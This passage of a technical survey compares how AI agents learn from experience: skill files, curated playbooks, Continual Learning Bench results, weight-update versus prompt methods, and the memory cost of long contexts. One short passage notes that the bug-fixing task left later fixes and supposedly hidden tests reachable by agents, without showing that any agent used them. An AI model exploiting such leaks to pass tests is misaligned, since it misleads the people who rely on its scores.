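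In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model. The model attempted tasks with a draft skill, examined the records to see why it had failed, and revised the skill, producing up to four revised versions. A reviewer in a separate context rejected revisions that changed nothing important or that the agent never opened. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, the agent succeeded 60.7% of the time with these skills and 56.4% with the human-written ones.

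The model had an advantage in this comparison because it could revise its skills after scored attempts, whereas the human experts had to write theirs independently of the benchmark. Even so, the result contradicts the idea that models can't write useful procedures. *SkillAlchemy* (2026) reports a similar result for its own method of generating skills. Across four combinations of agent and model, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the average success rate was 55.8% with generated skills, 1.5 points higher than with human-written ones. In media tasks, however, the generated skills often described the overall procedure but left out exact steps and settings at the points where attempts tended to fail.

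Scores from different papers are not directly comparable because SkillsBench has changed some of its tasks, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out. Comparisons within each paper still suggest that practice and feedback matter more than whether a person or a model writes the file.

Agents can also pass on procedures that have already worked. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a product from the company Zep that turns one agent's successful attempts, once verified by software, into skills for other agents. The skills raised the success rate in all 26 combinations tested. On one benchmark, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed about 57% to 58% of the tasks with the skills, compared with 52.8% for a single run by the stronger model that had produced them. In each combination on that benchmark, the skills helped the agent complete 73 to 94 tasks it had previously failed, but caused it to fail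 14 to 32 tasks it had previously completed. Zep has an interest in these results, but the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* also finds that skill libraries usually work better when software tests each new entry before saving it.

### Choosing which lessons to keep

A verified success shows that an attempt worked as a whole, but not which lessons in the agent's notes contributed to it. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could identify those lessons. They used three models, three benchmarks and two systems for writing playbooks.

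They instead measured each lesson's effect in a randomised experiment. Suppose an invoicing assistant has the lesson about freight in its context for a random half of 40 practice invoices. If it gets 17 of 20 right with the lesson and 13 of 20 right without it, the estimated effect is 20 percentage points. The method keeps lessons that help and discards the rest. It also builds several playbooks and uses whichever does best on new practice tasks, or none if that works better.

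| What the agent had in context | Average success |
|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.1 |
| Lessons chosen by the agent | 53.8 |
| The whole playbook | 55.5 |
| The best result of the randomised method | 66.9 |

The agents' own selection was no better than having no playbook. The same procedure for writing notes sometimes produced a useful playbook and sometimes one that lowered success by as much as 69.6 points. The randomised method's gain shows that the notes contained useful lessons the agents had failed to identify, although some of the gain came from choosing among several playbooks.

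This supports the view that current models are better at following a good procedure than at deciding which lessons to write down. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) likewise found, across 19 agent-model combinations, that skills changed how closely models followed the recommended steps. But agents may choose lessons poorly because they lack evidence, which more intelligence would not fix. After one successful attempt, neither a model nor a person could tell whether the attempt would have succeeded without a particular note. A developer who has watched the agent make the same mistake for weeks has much better evidence.

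### Whether training improves note-taking

Another explanation is that companies have trained models to solve tasks but not to write notes that help a fresh copy solve the next task. The prosaic proposal for continual learning would add this training. If it works, a company could do it before release, and the deployed model could then learn through notes while its weights stayed fixed.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) offers some direct evidence from small models trained with reinforcement learning in four environments where they could create, search and revise files. The reward depended only on whether the model completed the task. After training, a four-billion-parameter model had a higher average success rate than the memory systems that used no training, and also beat a method trained to compress its context. In one example, it wrote down information and used the note after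 the original had dropped out of its context window.

*Dynamic Agent Skills* describes a more targeted method called SkillMaster, which rewards a model's changes to a skill according to how much they improve results. This comes closer to training the judgement that Pham and colleagues found lacking.

Better instructions can also improve note-taking without any weight update. In *Skill∞*, Tao and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna follow a written procedure for improving skill files and let it revise that procedure. The revisions raised the success rate from 55.9% to 60.7%, so part of the weakness may lie in the instructions models receive for writing skill files rather than in their weights.

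The evidence that training helps is still limited. The experiments with file notes tested only models with up to nine billion parameters, and each model's notes lasted for a single task. They don't show whether training would help a much larger model decide which corrections to save for later tasks.

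## Continual Learning Bench: whether frontier systems improve with experience

Most benchmarks can't show whether an AI system gets better at later tasks by learning from earlier ones, because their problems are unrelated and the system starts each one afresh. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) instead arranges related problems in sequences. Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, helped build the benchmark.

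### Six jobs with something to discover

The problems in each sequence share a hidden structure. Nobody tells the system what it is, so the system has to work it out from the problems it has already seen:

| Task | Problems | What a system can learn along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 | What each table and column contains, before and after a migration |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three opponents |
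| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including those that are silent at the moment |
| Bug fixing | 19 | Where things are in two codebases and how to run their tests |
| Disease studies | 20 | How patients' traits affect survival, from studies that record different traits |
| Sales forecasts | 12 | How demand grows for each product and city |

The researchers tried to choose structures that models couldn't know from training, for example by inventing the disease. The bug-fixing task is weaker in this respect because both codebases are public.

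In the database task, the system answers questions about Amazon products and their reviews. The researchers abbreviated the column names (for example, "vrf" marks a verified purchase) and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A right answer scores 1 minus the fraction of those 15 queries the system used, and a wrong answer scores 0.

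Question 8 asks how many electronics purchases were verified. A system that has already found the electronics reviews and the "vrf" column needs one query and scores 0.93. A system that starts from scratch might need two more queries to find them, which would lower its score to 0.80.

After question 20, the researchers migrate the database. Electronics products get a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays. A system that keeps using the old column will get plausible but outdated prices.

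### Measuring what experience adds

Asawa and colleagues run each system twice on the same sequence of problems, once with its experience carried over and once with everything erased after each problem. The difference between the two scores is the gain. They make this comparison because a high score may come from a strong model rather than from learning, and scores may rise because the later problems are easier.

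Suppose two systems answer every database question correctly:

| System | Queries per question, reset each time | Queries with experience | Score, reset | Score with experience | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| B | 12 | 7.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

System A has the higher score, but B learned far more. To average gains across tasks with different scales, the researchers divide each gain by the most the system could have gained:

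normalised gain = (score with experience − score when reset) / (maximum score − score when reset)

This gives 0.04/0.40, or 10%, for A and 0.30/0.80, or 37.5%, for B. Normalised reward uses the same formula, but replaces the system's own reset score with that of GPT-5.4. A system with a normalised reward of 0% therefore does as well as GPT-5.4 without experience.

Raw scores can mislead in the same way with real models. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) later ran these tasks together with a set of banking problems. Claude Opus 5 scored 17.8% with no experience, while the older Opus 4.7 scored 9.2% with its history in context.

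A large gain can also be misleading. In the disease studies, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the twelve systems but the lowest score. It did very badly when reset and somewhat less badly with experience, but still worse than if it had predicted the study's average survival rate for every group of patients.

### Full history against dedicated memory

The simplest system keeps the full history of its work in context and drops text only if the window overflows. In the notepad system, the model keeps its own notes, which the software puts into the context at every step. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. The other systems are ACE, which uses a playbook, and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which work in one long conversation with compaction.

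The table shows normalised reward and gain from the paper, followed by the figures from the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*. Cost is for one run through all six tasks:

| System | Model | Reward, paper | Reward, leaderboard | Gain, paper | Gain, leaderboard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 19.6% | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
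| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 18.5% | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 14.8% | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Full history | Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 18.3% | 19.5% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 10.4% | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 9.2% | 16.4% | 15.5% | $8 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 5.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 6.6% | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
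| Notepad | Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 13.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2% | 0.3% | 9.4% | 8.1% | $13 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% | −7.6% | 6.2% | 3.6% | $15 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The clearest support comes from ACE, which cost more than three times as much as keeping the full history with the same model and gained less than half as much.

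Other comparisons between systems with the same model are less clear. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as the full history in the paper's results and slightly more on the leaderboard, for the same cost. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did better than the full history. The researchers tested Mem0 and ACE with only one model. The results show that dedicated memory has no reliable advantage over plain context, but they don't show that plain context is always better.

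Results for individual tasks suggest that the best kind of memory depends on the task. With GPT-5.4, Mem0's normalised gain on the database task was 36%, compared with 24% for the full history. On radio monitoring, Mem0's gain was 20%, compared with 38% for the full history. A database question often depends on one or two remembered facts, which a search can find. Mem0 may have done worse on radio monitoring because the report must cover up to 13 channels and Mem0 retrieves only ten memories at a time.

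Notes hurt performance most in poker. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the unit of stakes) when reset after every hand, 340 with its full history, but only 115 with the notepad. The opponent changes four times during the sequence, so the model may have applied notes about one player to the next. In an August talk (Snorkel AI, *Continual Learning Bench*, 2026), Asawa suggested that a model may be too confident in its existing notes to revise them, though he called this an intuition rather than a finding.

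*SCLATE* (2026) reports better results for memory on a different test. Across ten models and 346 rounds, every memory system did better than no memory. But in 11 of 50 comparisons, an added memory system did worse than the one already built into the agent program.

The leaderboard still lists the original twelve systems, so it doesn't show how much newer models have improved. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), an interview from June, Asawa said Anthropic had used the benchmark to test Claude Fable with a system that lets the model manage its own memory, and that this did better than similar systems with Opus or Sonnet. As in the experiments with skill files, the value of notes may depend heavily on the model that writes them.

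### How much the systems learned

The best average gain, 25.4%, hides large differences between tasks. The published scores give these normalised gains for Sonnet 4.6 with its full history:

| Task | Normalised gain |
|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | 71% |
| Database questions | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | 24% |
| Bug fixing | 23% |
| Disease studies | 7% |
| Poker | 3% |

Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of the total, and without it the average would be 16%. In that task, every system could also save data and programs in a workspace that persisted between forecasts. Much of the gain may have come from these files rather than from the history in the context window, so this task is a poor comparison between plain context and external memory.

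Philip and colleagues also found that, in the released version of the bug-fixing task, an agent could look up later fixes in the project's Git history, and the tests that were supposed to be hidden were already in its workspace. It isn't clear from the scores whether any agent took advantage of this.

In the database and radio tasks, the system mostly has to remember facts about its surroundings, such as the name of a column or the frequency of a transmitter. It learned much less in poker and the disease studies, where it has to infer a strategy or a relationship from many observations.

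A system with a normalised gain of 25% may be less than 75 points short of what a good learner would achieve. To reach the maximum on the database task, a system must answer every question without an exploratory query, including the first, when it knows nothing about the database. Snorkel AI says it is working on human scores, but none have been published.

The systems' failure to learn structure is clearer in poker. The opponents follow fixed rules, and one opponent never bluffs or folds. Asawa and colleagues estimate that an expert who knew those rules would win about 1,139 big blinds over the 120 hands. The best system won 343, and most of that came from its model's existing skill at poker.

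### Two ways of failing to learn

Asawa and colleagues describe two common failures. One is overreacting to the latest observation. In one sales run, the agent scored 0.945 and decided it had forecast too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York. It lowered its next forecast to about 230 a year for five years. That forecast scored 0.936, and the agent decided it had forecast too few. Its next forecast rose from 321 to 580 over five years.

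The agent had the full history but gave too much weight to the latest result. A sensible forecaster would have looked at several years of sales and chosen a forecast in between. A longer context window wouldn't correct this, because the agent already had the evidence it needed.

The other failure is that agents don't reuse earlier knowledge. By the fifteenth disease study, an agent had seen several studies that recorded family history, education and other traits. The new study left out the traits that defined 28 of the 36 groups of patients, so the agent had to estimate their survival rates from the earlier studies. Instead, it decided that the groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same survival rates. It scored 0.005 on a task where the average maximum is 0.162.

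Unlike in the failed search for Brandt's prices, the agent had the relevant information in its notes but dismissed it.

The database migration caused a similar problem. The system learns of the migration and is alerted when its answers are wrong, but Asawa said in the June interview that some models still had trouble discarding what they had learned about the old layout.

### Longer and mixed sequences

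Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that their sequences are shorter than many real deployments. Some of the sequences also fall far short of filling a modern context window. Bajaj (2026), in *Measure Learning at Steady State*, asked two models 174 questions about a single Formula 1 database. By the end, the full history had reached only 95,000 to 103,000 tokens, about a tenth of a million-token window. At that rate, 40 questions would take roughly 25,000 tokens. The benchmark therefore favours keeping the full history over taking notes, because notes can lose details and the system doesn't yet need the space they save.

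Bajaj compared a continuing conversation with a fresh one for each question:

| Model | Conversation | Correct answers out of 174 | Queries per question, last 40 questions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Fresh (three runs) | 65 to 67 | 4.6 to 5.6 | About $4.50 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Continuing | 74 | 0.95 | $9.92 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Fresh | 63 | 3.85 | $3.63 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Continuing | 87 | 1.08 | $11.10 |

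Experience nearly eliminated the need to explore, but using it cost two to three times as much because the model had to process a growing history. Compaction kept Luna's context near 26,000 tokens and its queries near one per question, but raised the total cost to $12.73.

Bajaj argues that short tests understate learning, because in one comparison Luna used 2.7 fewer queries per question in a continuing conversation than in fresh ones over the first 40 questions, and 4.6 fewer over the last 40. Most of that increase came from the fresh conversations needing more queries on the later questions. The continuing conversation needed only about one query by the second question. The model learned the layout quickly and had little left to learn, so the saving lasted but further experience didn't add much to it. Bajaj ran only one continuing conversation per model, so the differences in accuracy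 are uncertain.

Real work also mixes different kinds of task. Philip and colleagues shuffled all six sequences together with 97 banking problems, keeping the order within each sequence. They limited the history to 100,000 tokens, so the software dropped the oldest material once it passed that length. They also fixed the flaws in the sales and bug-fixing tasks. These are the normalised gains:

| Model | One shared history | Separate histories for related work | Separate memories and a choice of method |
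|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.9% | 22.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.3% | 30.7% | 38.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 2.8% | 15.9% | 20.7% |
| Opus 5 | −2.9% | 19.3% | 26.5% |

With one shared history, the average gain was only 1.5%, and Opus 5 did slightly worse than with no history. In the middle column, the model reads a short description of each existing history before a problem, then picks one or starts a new one, without labels saying which task the problem belongs to. In the last column, it can also choose a different kind of memory, such as a statistical model for sales figures. This last arrangement cost 65% to 72% less than the shared history.

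The experiment doesn't show whether the shared history failed because unrelated work interfered or because older lessons dropped out of it. Each separate history had its own 100,000-token limit, so together they could hold much more than the shared one. The researchers also chose their memory methods while working with these benchmark tasks, so the additional gains in the last column might be smaller on other tasks. Still, the success of separate histories shows that frozen models could use far more of their experience once software organised it. Choosing what to put in the context mattered much more here than the model's release date, since Opus 5 gained less than Opus 4.7 with the shared history and more with separate ones.

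The benchmark accepts systems that update their weights, but in these experiments Asawa and colleagues tested only methods that use context and external memory. In his August talk, Asawa cited a shortage of computing hardware and doubted that many existing methods for updating weights could handle realistic tasks. He still expects weight updates to overtake context-based methods eventually, because changing the model can also change how it explores and interprets new problems.

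## Eight update methods compared on one model

Testing Asawa's prediction requires running weight updates and context-based methods on the same tasks. In July 2026, researchers published a comparison of eight methods under the same rules. In most of their tests, they used Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, without letting it reason before answering.

### The eight methods

| Method | What it changes | How it works |
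|---|---|---|
| GEPA | The prompt | Rewrites the standing instructions and keeps the versions that score well |
| ACE | The prompt | Adds itemised lessons to a playbook |
| SFT (supervised fine-tuning) | The weights | Trains on the right answers |
| SDFT (self-distillation) | The weights | Trains the model to answer without a demonstration as it answers with one in view |
| GRPO | The weights | Makes attempts that beat their group's average more likely |
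| SDPO | The weights | Makes high-scoring attempts more likely than low-scoring ones |
| Cartridges | A trained KV cache | Condenses the material into a cache 2,048 tokens long, which the frozen model reads before each question |
| In-place TTT | Selected weights, for a short time | Adjusts them while the model reads an input, then resets them |

SDFT is a form of context distillation. Liu and colleagues describe SDPO as learning from a copy of the model that has read feedback. The name seems to refer to more than one procedure, so SDPO results from different papers may not be comparable.

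The methods had about 500 training examples at each stage. SFT, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO went through them once in batches of 32, so each made only about 16 weight updates per stage. SFT also needed very small updates, because larger ones ruined the model within about one stage.

### Reading the accuracy matrix

After each stage, the researchers test the model on every task, including the ones it has yet to learn. The scores form a matrix with a row for each stage and a column for each task. Suppose an invoicing assistant learns three jobs in turn:

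| After learning | Invoices | Returns | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Invoices | 80 | 46 | 30 |
| Returns | 74 | 70 | 36 |
| Disputes | 68 | 66 | 60 |

Let *a*(*i*, *j*) be the score on task *j* after stage *i*, with stage 0 for the original model, and let *T* be the number of tasks. Backward transfer measures what later learning did to earlier tasks:

backward transfer = Σ [*a*(*T*, *j*) − *a*(*j*, *j*)] / (*T* − 1), for *j* from 1 to *T* − 1

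In the example, invoices fell from 80 to 68 and returns from 70 to 66, so backward transfer is (−12 − 4)/2, or −8. A negative figure means forgetting. Forward transfer measures how much earlier learning helped with a task before the model trained on it:

forward transfer = Σ [*a*(*j* − 1, *j*) − *a*(0, *j*)] / (*T* − 1), for *j* from 2 to *T*

Returns had risen from 40 to 46 and disputes from 30 to 36 before their own stages began, so forward transfer is +6.

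Papers measure forgetting from different starting points. Liu and colleagues count only the change during the latest stage. By their measure, the assistant lost 6 points on invoices and 4 on returns while it learned disputes, so the average change is −5 instead of −8.

### Unrelated skills in sequence

In the first test of the July comparison, the model learns tool use, then calculations from financial reports, then biology. With the prompt methods, it adapted to each new domain quickly but lost earlier abilities, while with self-distillation it accumulated abilities more steadily. Changing the weights did not by itself prevent forgetting. When Liu and colleagues taught the same model the same three domains, it also forgot earlier tasks with GRPO, though less than with GEPA.

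Some of the losses in the July comparison may reflect wrong formatting rather than lost ability. Each domain requires its own answer format, and a correct answer in the wrong format scores zero. A model that calculates the right financial figure but presents it like a biology answer can still do the calculation, and one line of instructions might correct the format. The tests were also small. The tool-use test had 50 questions, so each question was worth two points.

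Longer training gives a clearer picture of how much weight updates forget. Ye, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning an Anchored Prompt Space for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models*, taught Qwen3-8B eight tasks in turn, including meeting summaries, code completion and arithmetic. They used 5,000 examples per task and went through them three to seven times, for roughly 120 to 270 updates per task. These are some of their results:

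| Method | Final average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.6 | |
| Fine-tuning | 58.9 | −10.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a small sample of old examples (replay) | 65.2 | −2.9 |
| Fine-tuning that also holds the model to its earlier answers (LwF) | 55.1 | +4.3 |
| Frozen weights with soft prompts (ProgPrompt) | 58.4 | 0.0 |
| Weights and soft prompts together (LAPS, the paper's method) | 67.5 | +1.2 |

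Plain fine-tuning lowered the model's score on earlier tasks by ten points, but replay removed most of that loss. A firm that keeps some of its old training examples can therefore avoid much of the forgetting.

A soft prompt is a short list of trained numbers that software places before the input. Each task has its own soft prompt and the model stays frozen, so learning a new task can't overwrite an earlier one, and forgetting is zero by design. The final average was still almost seven points lower than with replay, which suggests that the frozen model had learned less. This is some of the better evidence that updating the main weights helps a model acquire skills. It is less informative about written notes, because a soft prompt is a trained component like an adapter. The software was also given the task each question came from, information that a deployed assistant often lacks.

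Backward transfer can mislead. LwF had the best backward transfer in the table but the lowest average of any trained model, because it learned the tasks less well. The measure can also miss damage that happens before the first score used in its formula. For example, the original model scored 77.8 on one arithmetic task, but between 47.5 and 69.8 after training with each of the eight methods Ye and colleagues tested. Soft prompts with frozen weights gave the lowest score, and the table shows this 30-point loss as zero forgetting.

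### Facts that changed and facts that did not

The second test in the July comparison uses four snapshots of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026. Each of its three stages teaches the model facts whose recorded value changed between two snapshots. The model is then tested on 50 changed facts and 50 that stayed the same throughout. Each answer is scored from 0 to 1 by how well its words match the recorded value.

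GEPA did best on changed facts, scoring 0.18 at the first stage and 0.24 at the third. It could write a new fact into the prompt in one revision. But its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, because nothing in its procedure rewarded keeping them. ACE showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

Self-distillation (SDFT) did more damage, lowering the score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15, and it had trouble learning the changes. The researchers attribute this to the method's reliance on the model's own earlier beliefs. That reliance helps a model keep old knowledge but hinders it when the old knowledge is wrong. GRPO was the best of the weight-update methods. On changed facts it averaged 1.6 points above the original model, and 6.2 points above at its best stage, and these gains did not come at the expense of unchanged facts. Cartridges and In-place TTT barely changed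 either score.

The comparison may favour GEPA. Each stage had 500 changed facts for training and 50 for validation, and GEPA's procedure received rewards for its answers on the validation facts. If the two sets did not overlap, the weight-update methods were tested on changes that were not in their training data, so training could not have taught them the answers.

The data were also unreliable. One "changed fact" was São Paulo's twin city, with Buenos Aires as the right answer, but São Paulo has several twin cities, so an editor could change the recorded value when nothing in the world had changed. The researchers later built a cleaner version that kept only meaningful changes and gave credit for partly correct answers. On this version, the damage to unchanged facts almost disappeared. SDFT neither learned the new facts nor harmed the unchanged ones. SDPO and GRPO both reached about 0.22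 on changed facts at the last stage; the original model scored 0.17 in the SDPO comparison. These results still support the claim that self-distillation resists revision, but mostly not the claim that it corrupts other facts.

The text a model trains on may matter as much as the method. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. In one version, the model trained on the same sentence in two formats. In another, it trained on 24 varied examples for each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences. A good test question was whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen. (It would melt.)

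After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen when trained on repeated sentences and 46% when trained on varied examples. Three kinds of distillation gave 13% to 31%. Forcing each update to use a different part of the weights from earlier updates, a common remedy for interference, did not clearly improve the results.

To find out what protects an old fact, the researchers varied how they trained it and how they trained the ten facts that followed:

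| How they trained the first fact | Accuracy after ten facts trained as repeated sentences | Accuracy after ten facts trained with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The later training accounted for nearly all of the difference. A firm therefore can't protect a rule by training it in carefully once, because a careless later update can make it unusable. Even when the model trained on repeated sentences failed every question about a fact, it typically still gave the original sentence an unusually high probability, keeping 69% of the increase that training had produced.

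Placing the tested fact in the prompt gave 91% accuracy, but the grading was more lenient and the prompt contained no other facts to search through. Still, twenty sentences fit on a page, so there is little reason to train a model on a list this short.

### Six years of company filings

The third test asks a model to read a company's annual report and predict whether its share price will rise or fall over the next 30 days. The model learns from about 500 reports per year, in order from 2015 to 2020. After each year, the researchers test it on all six years and average its scores for past and future years separately. The original model was right about half the time, about what guessing would achieve.

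Unlike in learning a fact, no single report in this test reveals the answer. If a pattern exists, it is faint and spread over hundreds of cases. Training can add up many small adjustments without anyone stating the pattern, but the pattern has to be stated in a prompt.

The results seem to fit this account. SDFT's accuracy stayed near 50% on past years but rose to about 62% on future years. Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58% on both. GEPA and ACE got worse at predicting future years, and GEPA filled its prompt with general advice about financial analysis. A strategy based on only seven sections of each report would have made money before the Covid pandemic, but GEPA never found such a rule, although a profitable rule is much easier to find in hindsight than in advance.

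Changing the weights did not reliably improve results either. GRPO also got worse, probably because it reinforced answers that were right by luck, and SFT stayed near chance. SDFT's 62% is also weak evidence. By the end of the sequence, the only future year left was 2020, with 50 test reports, so 62% means 31 correct answers. Coin flips would get at least that many right about 6% of the time, so one such result is unsurprising across eight methods and several years.

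### Chains of actions in a web app

In the last test, an agent carries out a chain of steps in a copy of a web application such as Gmail, and each step depends on the one before. For example, it creates a label, renames it, and then applies it to a particular email. Software checks the application's state after each step, and the chain counts as a success only if every step succeeds.

Both methods the researchers tried here helped. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B completed no chain of three or more steps. Afterward, it completed 40% of three-step chains, 20% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. An ACE playbook raised the success of the larger Qwen3-32B on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%.

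These figures can't show which method is better, because the playbook and the fine-tuning used different models and very unequal amounts of experience. The playbook drew on about 25 to 30 chains, while the small model trained on 1,360 successful runs for the three-step chains alone. Its training runs came from other models, either Qwen3-32B or, for the longest chains, one with 235 billion weights. This is a good way to prepare a small model before release, but a deployed agent that fails at every three-step chain has no successes of its own to train on. The playbook had a different advantage, because there was no held-out test and its notes may have covered the same chains that the researchers used to score it.

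The researchers attribute the decline on longer chains to the growing record of earlier steps, but compounding failures explain much of it. If each step independently succeeds 74% of the time, the agent will complete about 41% of three-step chains, 22% of five-step chains and 5% of ten-step chains, close to what the fine-tuned model achieved. That model completed only 60% of single-step tasks, so the tasks were not equally hard at every length, but the decline alone doesn't show that the agent was losing track as the record grew.

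A larger context window did not prevent the decline. Without any learning, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which has a million-token window, fell from 47% on single-step Gmail tasks to 7% on three-step chains. DeepSeek V3.2, with a window about an eighth as large, fell from 70% to 30%.

### Whether prompts alone fall short

The researchers conclude that no one method suits every kind of change, and that some adaptation has to happen in the weights. The first claim is well supported, since different methods did best on different tests, and some that did well on one did badly on another. The second claim depends on three failures of the prompt methods, which lost earlier skills, damaged unchanged facts and did not find the pattern in the filings.

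The first two failures may come from keeping everything in a single text. Liu and colleagues' EFRE method, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives it several prompts to choose from, avoided most of the forgetting on the same three domains. Its final average score was 58.8, compared with 51.3 for GRPO, and its score on the financial questions fell by only 1.6 points during the biology stage.

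Liu and colleagues also tried this on six tasks from Continual Learning Bench:

| Model | Examples kept in context | GEPA | EFRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −3.5 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 22.2 | 29.5 | 36.3 |

How the text was organised made a large difference for both models, as it did when Philip and colleagues gave related problems separate histories. The choice of model mattered even more. Putting examples in context was the worst method for Qwen, but GPT-5.6-Luna scored higher with it than Qwen did with any method. A ranking of methods on Qwen3-8B is therefore a poor guide to what a frontier model could learn from text, and the July researchers acknowledge that larger models or reasoning could change their results.

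For facts that change, the obvious alternative is a database with one record per fact. The Wikipedia questions name both the subject and the relation, so a search would easily find the right record, and editing it would not change the others. None of the eight methods worked this way. A text that a model keeps rewriting is a much weaker form of memory than a database. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, cites an experiment in which such a text helped the agent at first but, as the rewriting continued, left it worse off than with no memory at all.

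The filings are a better candidate for something only weights can learn, since neither separate prompts nor a database would help anyone state a pattern they haven't noticed. But the evidence that any method found the pattern is weak. An agent that can run code could also fit a statistical model to the old reports and save it as a file, as the sales-forecasting agents on Continual Learning Bench could.

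The test also put weight updates at a disadvantage. Sixteen updates may be too few to learn a skill, and Ye and colleagues' longer training raised the average by about 19 points even without protection against forgetting. The July comparison shows that repeatedly rewriting one prompt is not enough for a small model. It does not show that text in general is insufficient, or how much weight updates could achieve with more training.

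### When the whole record fits in the context

An older benchmark points in the other direction, and Ding and colleagues cite it as evidence that memory outside the weights works better than weight updates. In the benchmark paper, *If an LLM Were a Character, Would It Know Its Own Story?*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models play characters in a version of *Hamlet* with the names changed and in newly written scripts. After each episode, they asked the model who its character was, what had happened, and how the character's relationships had changed.

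They tried two ways of using context and two of changing a trained part of the model. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on *Hamlet*:

| How the model received the earlier episodes | Identity | Events | Relationships | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text in context | 74.2 | 58.8 | 43.7 | 58.0 |
| Summary in context | 73.5 | 54.2 | 42.1 | 47.0 |
| LoRA adapter | 69.1 | 53.6 | 22.7 | 25.6 |
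| Knowledge editing, which changes how the model responds to particular facts | 67.3 | 43.7 | 19.2 | 21.9 |

The overall scores exaggerate the gap between the full text and the adapter. No single weighting of the three question types produces all four overall scores, so the separate scores for each type are safer to use. The full text beat the adapter by only about 5 points on identity and events, but by 21 on relationships. To describe two characters' current relationship, a model has to combine several scenes and give priority to the latest, which is easier with all the scenes in context. The adapter also trailed by 14 points on relationships on the newly written scripts, which the model can't have seen in training.

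*Hamlet* is a flawed test even with new names, because models sometimes predicted parts of the plot that hadn't happened yet. With every method, scores tended to fall as the story went on, and they fell fastest with knowledge editing.

The two studies disagree mainly because they tested different kinds of text and different kinds of learning. Fan and colleagues' best method adds each episode to the context without overwriting earlier scenes, and the whole record fits and contains the answer. GEPA and ACE have to reduce hundreds of examples to instructions that will work on new problems. Fan and colleagues asked mostly about facts and tested no new procedure, so their result supports keeping a record in context but doesn't show that a frozen model can learn a skill that way.

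The July study could have tested the same approach with a ninth method that kept every changed Wikipedia fact and its date in the context. At about 20 tokens each, the 1,500 training facts would total about 30,000 tokens, which would just about fit in Qwen3-8B's context window without extending it.

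## The cost of carrying a manual in context or training it in

Suppose the invoicing firm collects its pricing rules, return procedures and customer terms in a manual of 100,000 tokens, about 250 pages. It can keep the whole manual in the context window, retrieve a few pages at a time, or train the manual's contents into the model. The cheapest choice depends on how often people use the manual, how often the firm revises it, and whether other users share it.

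### Memory for the keys and values

While the manual is in context, the KV cache holds keys and values for every token in every layer. A layer runs several attention units, called heads, side by side. The cache takes up this many bytes:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. The configuration that Qwen publishes for Qwen3-8B lists 36 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 16-bit precision, which means two bytes per number. One token therefore takes

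2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes

and the whole manual takes 14.7 GB. The model's own weight files, as Qwen distributes them, total 16.4 GB. A manual of about half a megabyte as plain text thus needs nearly as much memory as the model.

The cache would be four times larger without grouped-query attention, a design described in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The model has 32 query heads, and each group of four shares one set of keys and values. The manual is also too long for the model's context window without YaRN, an extension method listed in Hugging Face's *Qwen3 8B GGUF*.

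### How long the model takes to read it

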